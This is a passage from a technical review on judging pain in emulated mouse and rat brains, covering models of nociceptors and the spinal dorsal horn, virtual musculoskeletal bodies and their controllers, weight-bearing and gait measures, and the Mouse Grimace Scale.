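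A nociceptor has many endings, and their layout affects its output. In the computer model in *A model for a nociceptor terminal and terminal tree* (Barkai, Butterman and colleagues, 2020), the response depended on the length and position of each ending, and the neuron fired more when a capsaicin-like current activated several endings together. A model that represented each nociceptor's endings as a single point in the skin would leave out this summation.

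### Conduction along the axon

*Modeling activity-dependent changes of axonal spike conduction in primary afferent C-nociceptors* (Tigerholm, Petersson and colleagues, 2014) presents the most influential model of how spikes then travel along the axon. It simulates a human C fiber by calculating how ions move through the channels in its membrane. Spikes travel along the model axon at 0.69 meters per second, in line with recordings from people, so a signal takes about a second and a half to cover a meter. The model also reproduces activity-dependent slowing, in which spikes travel more slowly when the fiber has been firing repeatedly. Sodium building up inside the axon accounted for most of the slowing. Because of this slowing, the pattern of spikes that reaches the spinal cord differs from the pattern that left the skin.

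*A modelling study to dissect the potential role of voltage-gated ion channels* (Maxion, Kutafina and colleagues, 2023) adapted this model to C fibers that do not respond to pressure in healthy skin. It compared the model with recordings from healthy people and from patients with small fiber neuropathy, a disease of the thin sensory fibers. In patients with pain, conduction returned to normal faster after repeated firing. Changing only a single channel, the sodium-potassium pump or the resting voltage did not reproduce this in the model, but a combination of changes did. With the resting voltage held constant, the opposite changes to the pump and channels had the same effect, so a model fiber can match a patient's recordings even if its pump and channels differ from the patient's.

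The study used electrical pulses, which start spikes without the heat or pressure channels, so its success is little evidence that a model nociceptor would respond properly to a hot lamp. The study also modeled human fibers, and Maxion and colleagues say that rodent skin lacks the pressure-insensitive type, in which case an emulated mouse should not have it.

Later models are either more detailed or faster. *Nociceptor sodium channels shape subthreshold phase, upstroke, and shoulder of action potentials* simulates how different sodium channels contribute to a spike in C and A-delta fibers. When the researchers made one channel, Nav1.7, open at a voltage 8 millivolts lower than usual, a current previously too weak to trigger a spike triggered one. Maxion, Tigerholm and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the memory of unmyelinated axons*, leave out the channels. In their model, each earlier spike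 speeds up or delays the next one by an amount that depends on how long ago it occurred, a rule they fitted to 95 human fibers. The model is fast enough to simulate axons a meter long, but it can't show the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels.

Most of the necessary measurements do not exist. *Modulation of human dorsal root ganglion neuron excitability by Nav1.7 inhibition* points out that experimenters usually record from the cell bodies of sensory neurons and know very little about the electrical behavior of the endings where spikes start, the axons that carry them or the branches that pass them on in the spinal cord.

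### Models of the dorsal horn

In 1965 Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed that a "gate" in the dorsal horn controls how much of a nociceptive signal reaches the brain. In their circuit, touch fibers and nociceptive fibers both excite the neurons that transmit to the brain, while inhibitory neurons reduce that transmission. Touch fibers close the gate by exciting the inhibitory neurons, and nociceptive fibers open it by suppressing them. This would explain why rubbing a bruised elbow helps. Ropero Peláez and Taniguchi (2015), in *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited*, simulated a version in which the nociceptive fibers only excite their targets, and found that simulated touch at the injured place still blocked the signal.

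According to the review *Mathematical and Computational Models for Pain*, the first quantitative model of pain appeared in 1981. It ran from receptors in the skin to the cortex and had more than 70 parameters, though it left out some of the inhibition between pathways for simplicity. Many later models represent whole populations of neurons by their average firing rates. *Modeling the daily rhythm of human pain processing in the dorsal horn* (Crodelle, Piltz and colleagues, 2019) describes one built to study why people are usually least sensitive to pain in the afternoon, while patients with neuropathic pain are often most sensitive then.

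Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn*, modeled the neurons individually. According to the entry *Spinal Dorsal Horn Network Model* in a public database of neural models, the circuit receives spikes from touch fibers, A-delta fibers and C fibers at rates that match recordings. Several types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons process these spikes, and the output is the firing of projection neurons, which carry signals to the brain. The researchers knew roughly which types of neurons connect but not how strongly, so they searched for connection strengths that gave realistic output over a range of pressures on the skin. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best solutions found so far. They then weakened inhibition and deleted particular types of neurons, and the output changed as it had in animal experiments.

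The search found very different sets of connection strengths that worked equally well. Medlock and colleagues suggest that this may be why circuits respond differently to the same injury. Two spinal models used in an emulation could therefore send the brain identical signals when the mouse is healthy but different signals after an injury, when researchers most need the models to be accurate.

More recent work has concentrated on how touch becomes painful. *Network model of nociceptive processing in the superficial spinal dorsal horn* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which a loss of inhibition opens a path from touch fibers to projection neurons that normally respond only to noxious stimuli. *Mechanisms for dysregulation of excitatory-inhibitory balance underlying allodynia* (2025) explores several small circuits in which a similar imbalance could arise. Medlock and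 colleagues fitted their model to pressure alone, and its description includes no motor neurons. The model could supply an emulated brain with the signals that a von Frey filament evokes, but it could not move the paw, and nobody has shown that it would respond correctly to a hot lamp.

### Touch sensors in *Mus siliconus*

Existing virtual bodies rarely provide the input that these spinal models need. In *The embodied brain*, a review of models that join a nervous system to a body, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) note that the bodies often lack detailed sensory organs.

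A proposal from September 2026 is unusual in giving the sense of touch a central place. Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026), in *Mus siliconus*, outline a "digital twin" of a mouse with a skeleton, muscles, simplified neurons and sensors for touch and body position. They give an equation for the signal *I* from touch sensor *i*:

$$I_i = k_i\,[F_i - F_{\text{th},i}]_+$$

Here *F* is the force pressing straight into the skin at the sensor, *F*~th~ is a threshold and *k* scales the signal. The brackets with a plus sign mean a negative result counts as zero. If the threshold is 5 mN, a force of 3 mN produces no signal and a force of 8 mN produces a signal of 3*k*. Oota and colleagues call this a minimal version and say it leaves out how real touch receptors adapt to steady pressure and respond to its direction.

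The proposal includes no nociceptors. Copying a touch sensor and raising its threshold would not create one, for several reasons.

A high force on a paw is not necessarily harmful. A 25-gram mouse standing on all four paws puts about 60 mN on each, over four times the force of the strongest von Frey filament in the usual range for mice. If each paw had one force sensor, a threshold high enough that standing didn't trigger it would also be too high for any of these filaments to trigger it. Giving each small patch of the paw its own sensor would help, because a filament concentrates its force on one patch. But the sensors would still not respond to heat or formalin, and their signals would stop as soon as contact ended, whereas a rat may lick a paw injected with formalin for most of an hour.

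Real nociceptors also change with injury. *Differential Axonal Conduction Patterns of Mechano-Sensitive and Mechano-Insensitive Nociceptors* (Petersson, Obreja and colleagues, 2014) describes how nerve growth factor, a protein that sensitizes nociceptors, makes the electrical behavior of pressure-insensitive C fibers more like that of pressure-sensitive ones. Oota and colleagues offer a more general equation that can include the sensor's internal state, and a modeler could use it to represent sensitization. They do not specify how that state should change after an injury.

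A sensor's effect on an animal depends on the neurons it connects to. Naked mole-rats have TRPV1 channels, and capsaicin strongly activates their nociceptors, yet they do not react to it as if it hurt. *Selective Inflammatory Pain Insensitivity in the African Naked Mole-Rat (Heterocephalus glaber)* looks for an explanation in the connections between those nociceptors and the dorsal horn. Similarly, a high-threshold sensor wired into an emulation's touch pathway would signal only a strong touch.

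In the thermal grill illusion, people feel burning pain when they touch alternating warm and cool bars, even though each bar is harmless alone. The traditional explanation, according to *Ineffectiveness of tactile gating shows cortical basis of nociceptive signaling*, is that warmth reduces activity in the pathway for cold, which normally inhibits certain nociceptive neurons in the spinal cord. Pain thresholds on individual sensors could not reproduce this illusion.

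### Stimulating a brain without a spinal cord

A researcher with a brain-only emulation could attach a model of the spinal cord, feed recorded activity into the pathways that rise to the brain, or apply no noxious stimulus.

Attaching a spinal model is the only one of these options that lets the brain influence the incoming signal, and it does so only if the modeler includes the descending controls. Ganley, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Descending inhibitory rostral ventromedial medulla neurons cause widespread antinociception*, found that some inhibitory neurons projecting down from the brainstem reduce responses to noxious stimuli across the body. These neurons also contribute to an effect in which one pain dulls another. If the attached cord lacks input from such neurons, the emulated mouse may overreact, and a researcher could mistake the effect of a missing connection for severe pain.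 If the modeler includes the input but tunes it to produce normal withdrawal, the withdrawal reflects the tuning and is poor evidence of the brain's contribution. Responses that the modeler did not use for fitting would be better evidence.

Feeding in recorded activity avoids modeling the skin and the spinal cord, but it would require recordings from many projection neurons, each matched to the right targets in the emulated brain, mostly in the brainstem's parabrachial area. A recording can't change in response to what the emulation does, so pulling the paw away would not end the stimulus. It also reflects the state of the animal it came from. If that rat was frightened and its brain was suppressing the signal, the recorded signal would already be weak, and the emulated brain might register the stimulus as mild. Browne, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a group of projection neurons whose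 axons also branch within the spinal cord, and input to the brain alone would leave out the effects of those branches.

Recorded input can also produce misleading signs of pain. The parabrachial area can trigger escape without higher brain regions, so strong stimulation there might make an emulated mouse run whether or not the rest of its brain was accurate. A useful control would replay the same spikes with their timing scrambled, or send them to neighboring neurons. If the mouse ran just as fast, its running would be weak evidence that it had processed a noxious signal.

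Applying no stimulus avoids these errors but rules out evoked tests. It also may not prevent pain, because a brain may be in pain without any noxious input.

### Pain without input from the body

Ropero Peláez and Taniguchi use their gate circuit to simulate phantom limb pain, among other conditions, though its causes remain uncertain. The cut nerves may keep firing and supply much of the signal, so phantom limb pain proves only that pain can occur without the limb.

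Deafferentation pain, which follows the loss of sensory input to part of the nervous system, is a closer parallel to a brain without a body. When an accident tears the nerves of the arm out of the spinal cord, the person often has severe pain in an arm that can no longer feel touch. Nociceptors in the arm cannot be causing this pain, because their signals no longer reach the cord. Neurons in the damaged cord might still generate it, and a brain-only emulation has no cord. But Fisher and colleagues note that neuropathic pain can come from damage at any level of the nervous system, and some people develop it after a stroke that damages only the brain.

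A lack of sensory input does not always cause pain. Deuis and colleagues describe people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare genetic condition that prevents them from sensing tissue damage. They often injure themselves and tend to die young, but they do not usually have phantom pains. An emulation copied from an adult mouse would be more like an amputee, since its brain would have developed with a body and then lost it. Whether it would develop deafferentation pain may depend on plasticity. Some of the changes that follow lost input take days or longer, and an emulation with fixed connections could not undergo them.

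Giving an emulated brain no sensory input is also unnatural. A resting mouse's brain constantly receives signals about touch, temperature and the position of its limbs, so setting them all to zero simulates a massive loss of sensation. A researcher could run two copies of the emulated brain, one with ordinary background signals from a simulated body and one with none. If only the copy without signals showed signs of distress, the missing input would be a likely cause, and it would be better to restore it than to conclude that a brain without nociceptors cannot feel pain.

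## Guarding, posture and gait in a virtual body

A noxious signal that reaches the brain can change how an animal stands and moves. A mouse keeps its weight off a sore paw, and a monkey with stomach pain may sit hunched over. An emulated animal can show such signs only through a virtual body. In many virtual bodies, including that of Eon's fly, an artificial network trained on recorded movements or rewards controls the detailed movements. If the body limps, a researcher has to find out whether the emulated brain or this network produced the limp.

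### Scoring posture and movement

An animal guards an injured body part by holding or moving it in a way that protects it. *Nociceptive Sensitization by Activation of Protease-Activated Receptor 2* gives a scoring method for rats with a surgical cut in one hind paw. The rat stands on a plastic mesh, and an observer watches its hind paws for one minute in every five over an hour. A paw scores 0 if it presses on the mesh hard enough to blanch or distort the skin, 1 if the wound just touches the mesh, and 2 if the wound is completely off the mesh. The twelve scores add up to a total between 0 and 24. In *Influence of androgenic blockade with flutamide on pain behaviour*, control rats had a median guarding score of 14 two hours after surgery and 1 a week later.

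*Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors* (Mogil, Graham and colleagues, 2010) defines several briefer signs in mice. Licking includes only licks to the toes or footpad outside the mouse's normal washing routine. Lifting means holding a hind paw in the air when the mouse isn't walking, rearing, licking or shifting position. Flinching means shaking the hind limb, usually fast. Observers time the licking and count the lifts and flinches.

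Writhing is a response to pain in the abdomen. In *Protectin DX reduces inflammatory pain initiated by superoxide anion in mice*, observers counted writhes over 20 minutes, recording one each time a mouse stretched its hind limbs while slowly contracting its abdominal wall. A hunched animal rounds its back and lowers its head, and observers usually grade the posture by eye.

Machines can measure uneven weight bearing. The simplest has a separate scale under each hind paw. In *Chemogenetic Silencing of NaV1.8-Positive Sensory Neurons*, researchers took three readings of three seconds from each mouse and calculated the injured side's share of the total. Other machines let the mouse walk freely on a floor of pressure sensors. In *Nav1.9 Channel Contributes to Mechanical and Heat Pain Hypersensitivity*, the floor had a 44-by-44 grid of sensors and recorded ten times a second for five minutes.

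Researchers can rate limping by eye or measure it with equipment. *Response to pregabalin and progesterone differs in male and female rat models* uses a scale from 0 (the rat doesn't use the limb) to 4 (normal use). Mogil and colleagues used CatWalk, a glass walkway that lights up wherever a paw touches it. The brightness of a print indicates how hard the paw pressed, and the system also measures how long each paw stays down and whether the steps follow a normal sequence.

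People who care for laboratory monkeys check for pain by looking for a crouched posture, a limb held off the ground or a reluctance to climb. They mostly judge these signs by eye, and a monkey may hide them while a person is in the room. Scales under the hind feet would miss much of a monkey's limb use, since it also climbs, hangs and sits with its hands free.

### How well these signs track pain

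Mogil and colleagues tested whether the signs can be used to detect the ongoing pain that nerve damage is supposed to cause. They tied ligatures around the sciatic nerve in one hind leg of some mice and gave others a sham operation or none. They filmed the mice for an hour on four days over the following month, and the person scoring the films didn't know which group each mouse was in. Grooming and licking took up less than 3 percent of the time, and lifts and flinches each occurred less than once every two hours. The injured mice did none of these things more than the others, although a separate group with the same injury clearly had allodynia.

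A different operation, which cuts some branches of the sciatic nerve, changed the gait of mice from all 22 strains tested, but Mogil and colleagues doubt that the change was a sign of pain. The gait change was greatest on the first day and then partly subsided, whereas allodynia peaked on the fourth day and stayed there for the rest of the month. Strains with more allodynia did not have larger gait changes (correlation -0.28, not statistically significant). Morphine, gabapentin and a numbing cream each reversed the allodynia without improving the gait. The surgery also cuts the axons of motor neurons, so the mice may have walked oddly because their muscles were weak.

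*Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors* (Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues, 2017) likewise attributes the gait problems after nerve injury to motor damage. Inflammation also impaired gait, but the size of the change was unrelated to how sensitive the mice had become.

Other evidence gives more support to gait as a pain indicator. Mogil and colleagues cite a study of 12 rats in which gait changes after nerve injury correlated with allodynia at 0.61 to 0.67, and experiments in which morphine and anti-inflammatory drugs reduced gait changes caused by arthritis. *Thermal hyperalgesia and dynamic weight bearing share similar recovery dynamics* reports that weight bearing recovered along with sensitivity to heat in mice with a trapped sciatic nerve. Overall, a limp seems to be better evidence of pain when it follows a wound or an inflamed joint than when it follows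 nerve damage.

An emulation might help separate pain from weakness as causes of a limp. A programmer could damage only the sensory axons in a mixed nerve, which is hard for a surgeon to do without also cutting motor axons. If the emulated mouse still limped, muscle weakness could not be the reason.

### Mouse, rat and monkey bodies

*A Whole-Body Musculoskeletal Model of the Mouse* (Ramalingasetty, Danner and colleagues, 2021) describes a virtual mouse that weighs 34 grams and has 108 bones and 225 rotational joints. Each hind limb has 42 muscle units and each forelimb has 17. The hind limb muscles come from an earlier model built from adult mice, but the forelimb muscle attachments come partly from an atlas of a mouse embryo, because adult data were lacking. The joints between vertebrae can bend forward, backward and sideways, but the spine has no muscles to move them. The model also leaves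 out the shoulder muscles that start at the spine, and the head has a hinged jaw but no facial muscles. The published tests cover the leverage of the limb muscles but not standing or walking.

Newer models cover the forelimb better. *A novel biomechanical model of the proximal mouse forelimb predicts muscle activity* (2025) adds muscles that run from the neck and trunk to the shoulder. When the model reproduced recorded reaching movements, its predicted muscle activity closely resembled recordings from some of the same muscles in live mice. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler arm with nine muscles and four joint angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. Both models were built for reaching, so they could simulate a mouse pulling back a sore forepaw but not how it distributes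 its weight.

The most developed virtual rat moves without muscles. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to make its body copy the movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum (a region involved in selecting and controlling movements) better than measurements of the rats' movements did. In a 2025 *Author Correction*, they fixed a bug in the processing of the neural recordings and found that their conclusions still held. The finding is about motor control in rats moving around an arena, and it doesn't show that any part of the network responds to injury.

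*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into open-source software for several animals. Its rat has 67 joint angles and 38 motors that apply torque (turning force) to the joints. It has sensors for speed, acceleration and rotation, and sensors for force, torque and touch on its four paws and skull, but no nociceptors. A torque motor supplies only the net turning force at a joint, so this rat can't tense opposing muscles to hold a sore joint still.

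To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues calculate contact only between the ground and the body's end effectors, which in the rat are the paws and skull. They do the same for the other bodies, except for a worm whose whole length touches the floor. None of the bodies can touch itself.

*Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) cites a whole-body musculoskeletal model of the Japanese macaque and a model of a primate arm that converts hand positions into joint angles, torques and muscle forces. The arm model could show a monkey withdrawing its hand, but showing a limp or a crouch would require a whole-body model. A scaled-down macaque model would not move like a marmoset, which leaps and clings to tree trunks with its claws, so an emulated marmoset would need its own body model.

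### Matching signs to bodies

The table compares what the whole-body mouse and the MIMIC-MJX rat could express if an emulated brain drove them.

| Sign | Whole-body mouse | MIMIC-MJX rat |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a hind paw | Leg muscles could lift and hold the paw | Motors could lift the paw, but small differences in contact may be lost |
| Flinching | Leg muscles could shake the paw | Possible only if the controller can make the movement |
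| Licking a paw | Has a jaw but no tongue, and lacks the spinal muscles to curl toward the paw | Could copy the posture, but the mouth and paw could not touch |
| Writhing | Has no abdominal muscles | Has no abdominal wall to contract |
| Hunching | Has the joints but not the muscles | Motors could bend the spine |
| Uneven weight bearing | Possible if a controller can make it stand | Possible, with force sensors on the paws |
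| Limping | Leg muscles could produce it | Possible only if the controller can make the movement |

When the table lists a muscle as missing, the motor command for it may still be readable. For example, the motor neurons that would round the back might fire even though the virtual mouse's back stays straight.

A virtual body can reproduce the movements of licking without the sensations. The recordings used to train the MIMIC-MJX rat include grooming. Its body parts can pass through each other, but it copies the movements well because real rats never push a paw through their own heads. When it licks a paw, though, neither the paw nor the mouth feels the contact. If licking relieves pain partly by stimulating touch fibers, as the gate theory suggests, this rat would get no relief from it and might lick for longer or give up sooner than a real rat. It could not hold one paw with another. It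 also could not lie down, because its belly would sink through the floor.

Guarding does not require the animal to touch its own body, but scoring it requires precise paw positions. When the MIMIC-MJX controller copies a recorded movement, parts of the body are typically about 7 millimeters from where they should be. A rat can change its guarding score by moving its paw much less than that, because the score depends on whether the wound rests firmly on a mesh, just touches it or hangs clear. A large, lasting lift of the paw would be easier to interpret.

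### How a controller can hide or create a limp

The controller in MIMIC-MJX has two parts. The first condenses the next few poses in a recording into a short list of numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call a "motor intention". The second combines this list with signals from the body to set the motors. Training rewards the network for matching the recorded pose and penalizes it for using too much energy. Afterward, researchers can freeze the second part and replace the first with another source of intentions, which in an emulated rat would be the brain.

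This arrangement makes the rat move naturally, but it also limits what a brain could make the rat do. Zhang and colleagues had a new network make the rat walk at different speeds. When the network controlled the motors directly, the rat reached 2 meters per second with a jittery gait. When the network had to work through the frozen controller, the rat's gait looked like a real rat's, but it could not exceed about 0.6 meters per second, which was near the top of the range in the training recordings. If those recordings contained only healthy rats, an emulated rat in severe pain might likewise be unable to limp, so its normal gait would not be evidence that it was free of pain.

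A good controller also compensates for problems. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the virtual rat's head, the rat followed the recorded movements almost as accurately as before. A controller could likewise smooth out an irregularity that the brain's commands would otherwise cause.

The opposite error is a limp that the brain didn't cause. If engineers train the controller on recordings of lame mice, it may reproduce their limp whenever it receives signals from an injured paw. Even without such recordings, a controller rewarded for walking with little effort may learn to limp if one leg has weak muscles. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that modelers often leave the strength of a body's actuators (its muscles or motors) as an adjustable number because it is hard to measure. A slightly lower value on one side could unbalance the animal and cause a similar limp.

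### A worked example of weight bearing

Suppose an emulated mouse weighs 25 grams. When it stands still, the floor pushes up on its paws with a total force of about 245 millinewtons (mN). Before any injury, each hind paw carries 65 mN and the forepaws together carry 115 mN. A researcher then simulates inflammation in the left hind paw. Averaged over five minutes of standing, the left hind paw now carries 40 mN, the right hind paw 85 mN and the forepaws together 120 mN.

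*Novel multitarget analgesic candidate SZV-1287 demonstrates potential disease-modifying effects* gives a standard formula for the score, the percentage of the hind paws' load that one of them carries:

$$\text{left share} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{left}}}{F_{\text{left}} + F_{\text{right}}}$$

Before the injury, the left share is 100 × 65 / 130, or 50 percent. Afterward it is 100 × 40 / 125, or 32 percent.

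The score would miss pain in both hind paws. If each carried 40 mN and the forepaws took the other 165 mN, the left paw's share of the hind-paw load would still be 50 percent. The change would show in the forepaw load, which would rise from 47 to 67 percent of body weight. Similarly, *In vivo Mouse Intervertebral Disc Degeneration Models* notes that weight-bearing tests are harder to interpret for back pain because there is no healthy side for comparison.

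In a simulation, the body or its controller can also bias how weight is divided between the paws, a source of error that a live mouse doesn't have. When the body is motionless, the upward forces on its four paws must add up to its weight and must not tip it forward or sideways. Because these are three conditions on four forces, many sets of forces satisfy them. The joint torques and the physics engine's contact rules determine which set occurs. A researcher could check for bias by moving the inflammation to the right hind paw. The left share should then rise to about 68 percent. If it fell to 32 percent again, the fault would lie in the body or the controller.

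### Tracing a limp to the brain

Passing the mirror test would not show that the brain had shifted the weight, because the controller also receives signals from the paws. A more direct test is to record the brain's commands to the controller while the mouse stands uninjured, then simulate the inflammation and send the controller the recorded commands instead of the current ones. If the share of weight on the left stays near 32 percent, the controller or the body is producing the asymmetry. If it returns to about 50 percent, the asymmetry depends on how the brain's commands changed. Switching the brain off would be less informative, since the mouse might collapse.

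In the reverse test, the researcher sends commands recorded during the inflammation to an uninjured copy of the body. If the copy keeps weight off its left hind paw, the commands are enough to produce the sign. As a control, the researcher could also send scrambled commands, because a controller trained on lame mice might produce a limp in response to any unusual input.

Both tests should be short because recorded commands don't adjust to what the body does, so small errors build up. Even with continuous feedback, the MIMIC-MJX controller strayed too far from the recorded movement within two minutes in about 17 percent of its runs.

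The researcher can also compare the movement with the outgoing commands. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) calls the spinal cord's groups of motor neurons the "final common path" for signals to the muscles. In an emulation with a spinal cord, the researcher would measure the activity of the motor neurons for the muscles that support the left hind leg. If this activity fell after the injury but the mouse still stood evenly, the controller would be masking a change that a real body would show. If the activity didn't change but the mouse began to favor the leg, the cause would lie outside the brain and spinal cord. In a brain-only emulation, the researcher would have to measure the neurons that project toward the spinal cord, whose effect on any one muscle is harder to predict.

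These comparisons should use the same emulation before and after the injury. Comparing its commands with ones inferred from a real animal's movements is riskier, because different combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Leonardis and colleagues' virtual arm copied a mouse's reaches to within a millimeter on average, even though its biceps was far more active than the mouse's. Penalizing large commands during training brought the biceps activity closer to that recorded in the mouse but made little difference to the triceps.

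A simulated brain can also drive a virtual body without a trained controller. In *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model*, the firing rates of neurons in a simulated motor cortex directly set how hard a virtual mouse's muscles contract, and the lengths of the muscles feed back to the simulated sensory cortex. A learned gait can't mask the brain's output in this setup, but the connection skips the spinal cord, and the body has only one movable forelimb, with three joints and six muscles, attached to a lever. It can push and pull but can't walk. To produce a limp through realistic pathways, an emulated brain would have to be connected to a spinal cord model whose motor neurons drive the leg muscles of a whole body. The 2021 mouse has most of those muscles, but the spinal cord model would also have to generate walking, which the dorsal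 horn models built for pain research don't do.

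## Grimace scales and the virtual face

A mouse in pain often narrows its eyes and pulls back its ears. The motor neurons for the face are in the brainstem, so an emulation of only the brain could produce the commands for a grimace. But researchers score grimaces from photographs, so they could score the emulation's grimace only if it also had a virtual face.

### The Mouse Grimace Scale

Langford and colleagues introduced the Mouse Grimace Scale in 2010, and Whittaker, Liu and Barker (2021), in *Methods Used and Application of the Mouse Grimace Scale in Biomedical Research*, found 48 studies that had used it by late 2020. To develop the scale, the researchers injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which causes abdominal pain and writhing, and filmed them before and after. Specialists in human expressions of pain then compared still pictures and chose five features, called facial action units:

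- Orbital tightening: the eyelids narrow or squeeze shut.
- Nose bulge: the skin on the bridge of the nose becomes rounded.
- Cheek bulge: the cheek swells between the eye and the whiskers.
- Ear position: the ears move apart and back.
- Whisker change: the whiskers lie back against the face, stand forward or clump together.

A scorer gives each unit 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or doubtful, and 2 if it is severe. The score for the picture is the average. Suppose a mouse gets 2 for its eyelids, 1 for its nose, 1 for its cheeks, 2 for its ears and 1 for its whiskers:

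$$\frac{2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1}{5} = 1.4$$

Now suppose a virtual mouse makes the same expression, but its face has no soft tissue in the nose and cheeks. Only the eyelids, ears and whiskers can be scored:

$$\frac{2 + 2 + 1}{3} \approx 1.67$$

The score has risen although the expression is the same, because the two missing units scored below the mouse's average. Other expressions could score lower on the reduced scale. A mouse with a severe nose and cheek bulge and no other changes would score 0.8 on the full scale and 0 on the reduced one. A threshold for giving painkillers that a laboratory had set with five units would therefore be wrong for a face with three. Counting the missing units as zeros would not help, since the first mouse would then score 1.0. To set a new threshold, the researcher would have to rescore photographs of live mice on the same three units.

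Published scores already have this problem. Of the 48 studies, 18 left out or merged some units, and 10 added the scores up instead of averaging them. *Impact of three commonly used blood sampling techniques* left out whiskers because the researchers could not score them reliably, so its maximum total was 8 instead of 10. *Body temperature and mouse scoring systems as surrogate markers of death*, a study of sepsis in black mice, merged the nose and cheeks because the researchers could not tell the two bulges apart. It also used scores from 0 to 3 and counted ears lying flat against the body as normal, whereas the original scale treats ears drawn back as a sign of pain.

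Similar scales exist for rats, rabbits, ferrets, cats, sheep, pigs, cows and horses. *The Rat Grimace Scale* (Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues, 2011) introduced the version for rats, which has four units. One unit combines the nose and cheeks, which flatten in a rat in pain, according to *The Utility of Grimace Scales for Practical Pain Assessment in Laboratory Animals* (Mota-Rojas, Olmos-Hernández and colleagues, 2020). If a virtual mouse face were enlarged for use on a rat, its nose and cheeks would therefore move in the wrong direction.

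### Agreement between scorers

The scale's developers used the intraclass correlation to measure how well scorers agreed. It is 1 when scorers agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores for one picture vary as much as scores for different pictures. Their seven scorers reached 0.90. The scorers also judged whether each mouse was in pain and were right 72 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to over 97 percent in later work with high-definition video.

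Scorers agree much less on some parts of the face than on others. Hohlbaum, Corte and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of the Mouse Grimace Scale in C57BL/6JRj Mice*, had four people score 188 pictures of black mice, most of which had been under anesthesia. The intraclass correlation was 0.851 for the total score and 0.876 for the eyelids, but only 0.542 for the ears, 0.519 for the whiskers, 0.156 for the nose and 0.146 for the cheeks. The nose and cheeks are the same color as the rest of a black mouse's face, which makes a bulge there hard to see. *Can grimace scales estimate the pain status in horses and mice* reports better figures for mice, 0.557 for the nose and 0.644 for the cheeks.

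Agreement also varied over time, which the total doesn't show. It was 0.799 two and a half hours after anesthesia, when many faces had changed, but 0.556 beforehand and 0.329 two days later. The lower values are partly due to the statistic, because small disagreements reduce it more when all the mice look alike. Even so, the scale is least dependable for mice with mild signs or none.

Software can make scoring more consistent. In *GrimACE*, Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) describe a dark box with two cameras, and a neural network that scores the mouse's face over ten minutes. They tested it on 31 mice after a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull, and gave all of them painkillers. Scores were raised four hours after surgery. By 48 hours they were back to normal in one experiment but still slightly raised in the other. In the latter, staff who checked the mice's posture, coats,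 wounds and movement by eye had found nothing wrong. Eight mice that had no surgery kept low scores throughout.

On mice left out of its training data, the network's scores correlated at 0.87 with those of the expert whose scores had been used to train it. For the cheeks, the correlation was below 0.5. Two of the expert's trainees gave very different scores for the same pictures, so the correlation measures how well the network copies one person's judgment. Sturman and colleagues warn that the network may respond to anything in the picture, including implants, stitches and wet fur. Ear scores stayed high after surgery, possibly because the operation had moved the ears.

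A network trained on photographs might likewise treat the odd fur or lighting of a virtual mouse as part of its expression. It would be simpler to take the exact distance between the eyelids directly from the simulation. This would end the disagreement between scorers, but someone would still have to find out which distances in live mice correspond to scores of 1 and 2.

### Which kinds of pain change the face

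The scale's developers tested it with 14 common ways of causing pain. Grimacing was most likely when the pain lasted between about ten minutes and several hours, as after abdominal surgery or in the late phase of the formalin test. Pain in joints and internal organs caused more grimacing than pain near the surface. When the researchers inflamed the bladder with a drug, higher doses raised the scores and morphine lowered them. Morphine did not change the faces of uninjured mice.

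Brief stimuli have little effect on facial expression. Deuis and colleagues list the tail flick among the tests that produce no "pain face", so an emulated mouse that flicked its tail without grimacing would be behaving normally.

Researchers disagree about whether long-lasting nerve pain makes rodents grimace. The original study found no grimacing one, seven or fourteen days after injury to nerves of the hind leg, even when the experimenters put a clip on the injured paw. In *The grimace scale reliably assesses chronic pain in a rodent model* (2017), Akintola, Raver and colleagues tied a thread loosely around the infraorbital nerve, which carries sensation from the whisker pad. The median score rose from 0.47 to 1.27 after ten days in one group of rats, from 0.48 to 0.85 after 27 days in another, and from 0.48 to 0.99 after about three weeks in mice. Fentanyl, an opioid, lowered the rats'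 scores. Five of the 20 rats grimaced more but had not become more sensitive to touch, so a von Frey test alone would have missed whatever was affecting them.

*Amplified parabrachial nucleus activity in a rat model of trigeminal neuropathic pain* reports a similar result with a control group. Nine days after the operation, the median score was 1.25 in injured rats and 0.36 in rats that had sham surgery.

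Akintola and colleagues suggest that injuries to leg nerves may hurt less. They doubt that their surgery weakened the facial muscles, because the infraorbital nerve contains only sensory fibers. But the injured nerve serves part of the face that they scored, and abnormal sensation there might change how a rat holds its whiskers even without pain. The effect of fentanyl makes this less likely to explain the whole increase. Whittaker and colleagues found reports of raised scores up to a month after various injuries and considered the evidence strongest for nerve pain, though they did not grade the studies' quality.

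For now, a grimace weeks after a nerve injury is reasonable evidence of ongoing pain, but a relaxed face is only weak evidence that the animal is pain-free. If a researcher simulated sciatic nerve damage and the emulated mouse's face looked normal two weeks later, it would match the faces of live mice that may well have been in pain.

### The insula experiment

One experiment from the original study bears on whether grimacing reflects the unpleasantness of pain. The researchers destroyed cells in the front part of the insula on both sides of the brain in some mice and gave others sham lesions, then injected acetic acid into the abdomen. The mice with insula lesions grimaced less than those with sham lesions but writhed just as much.

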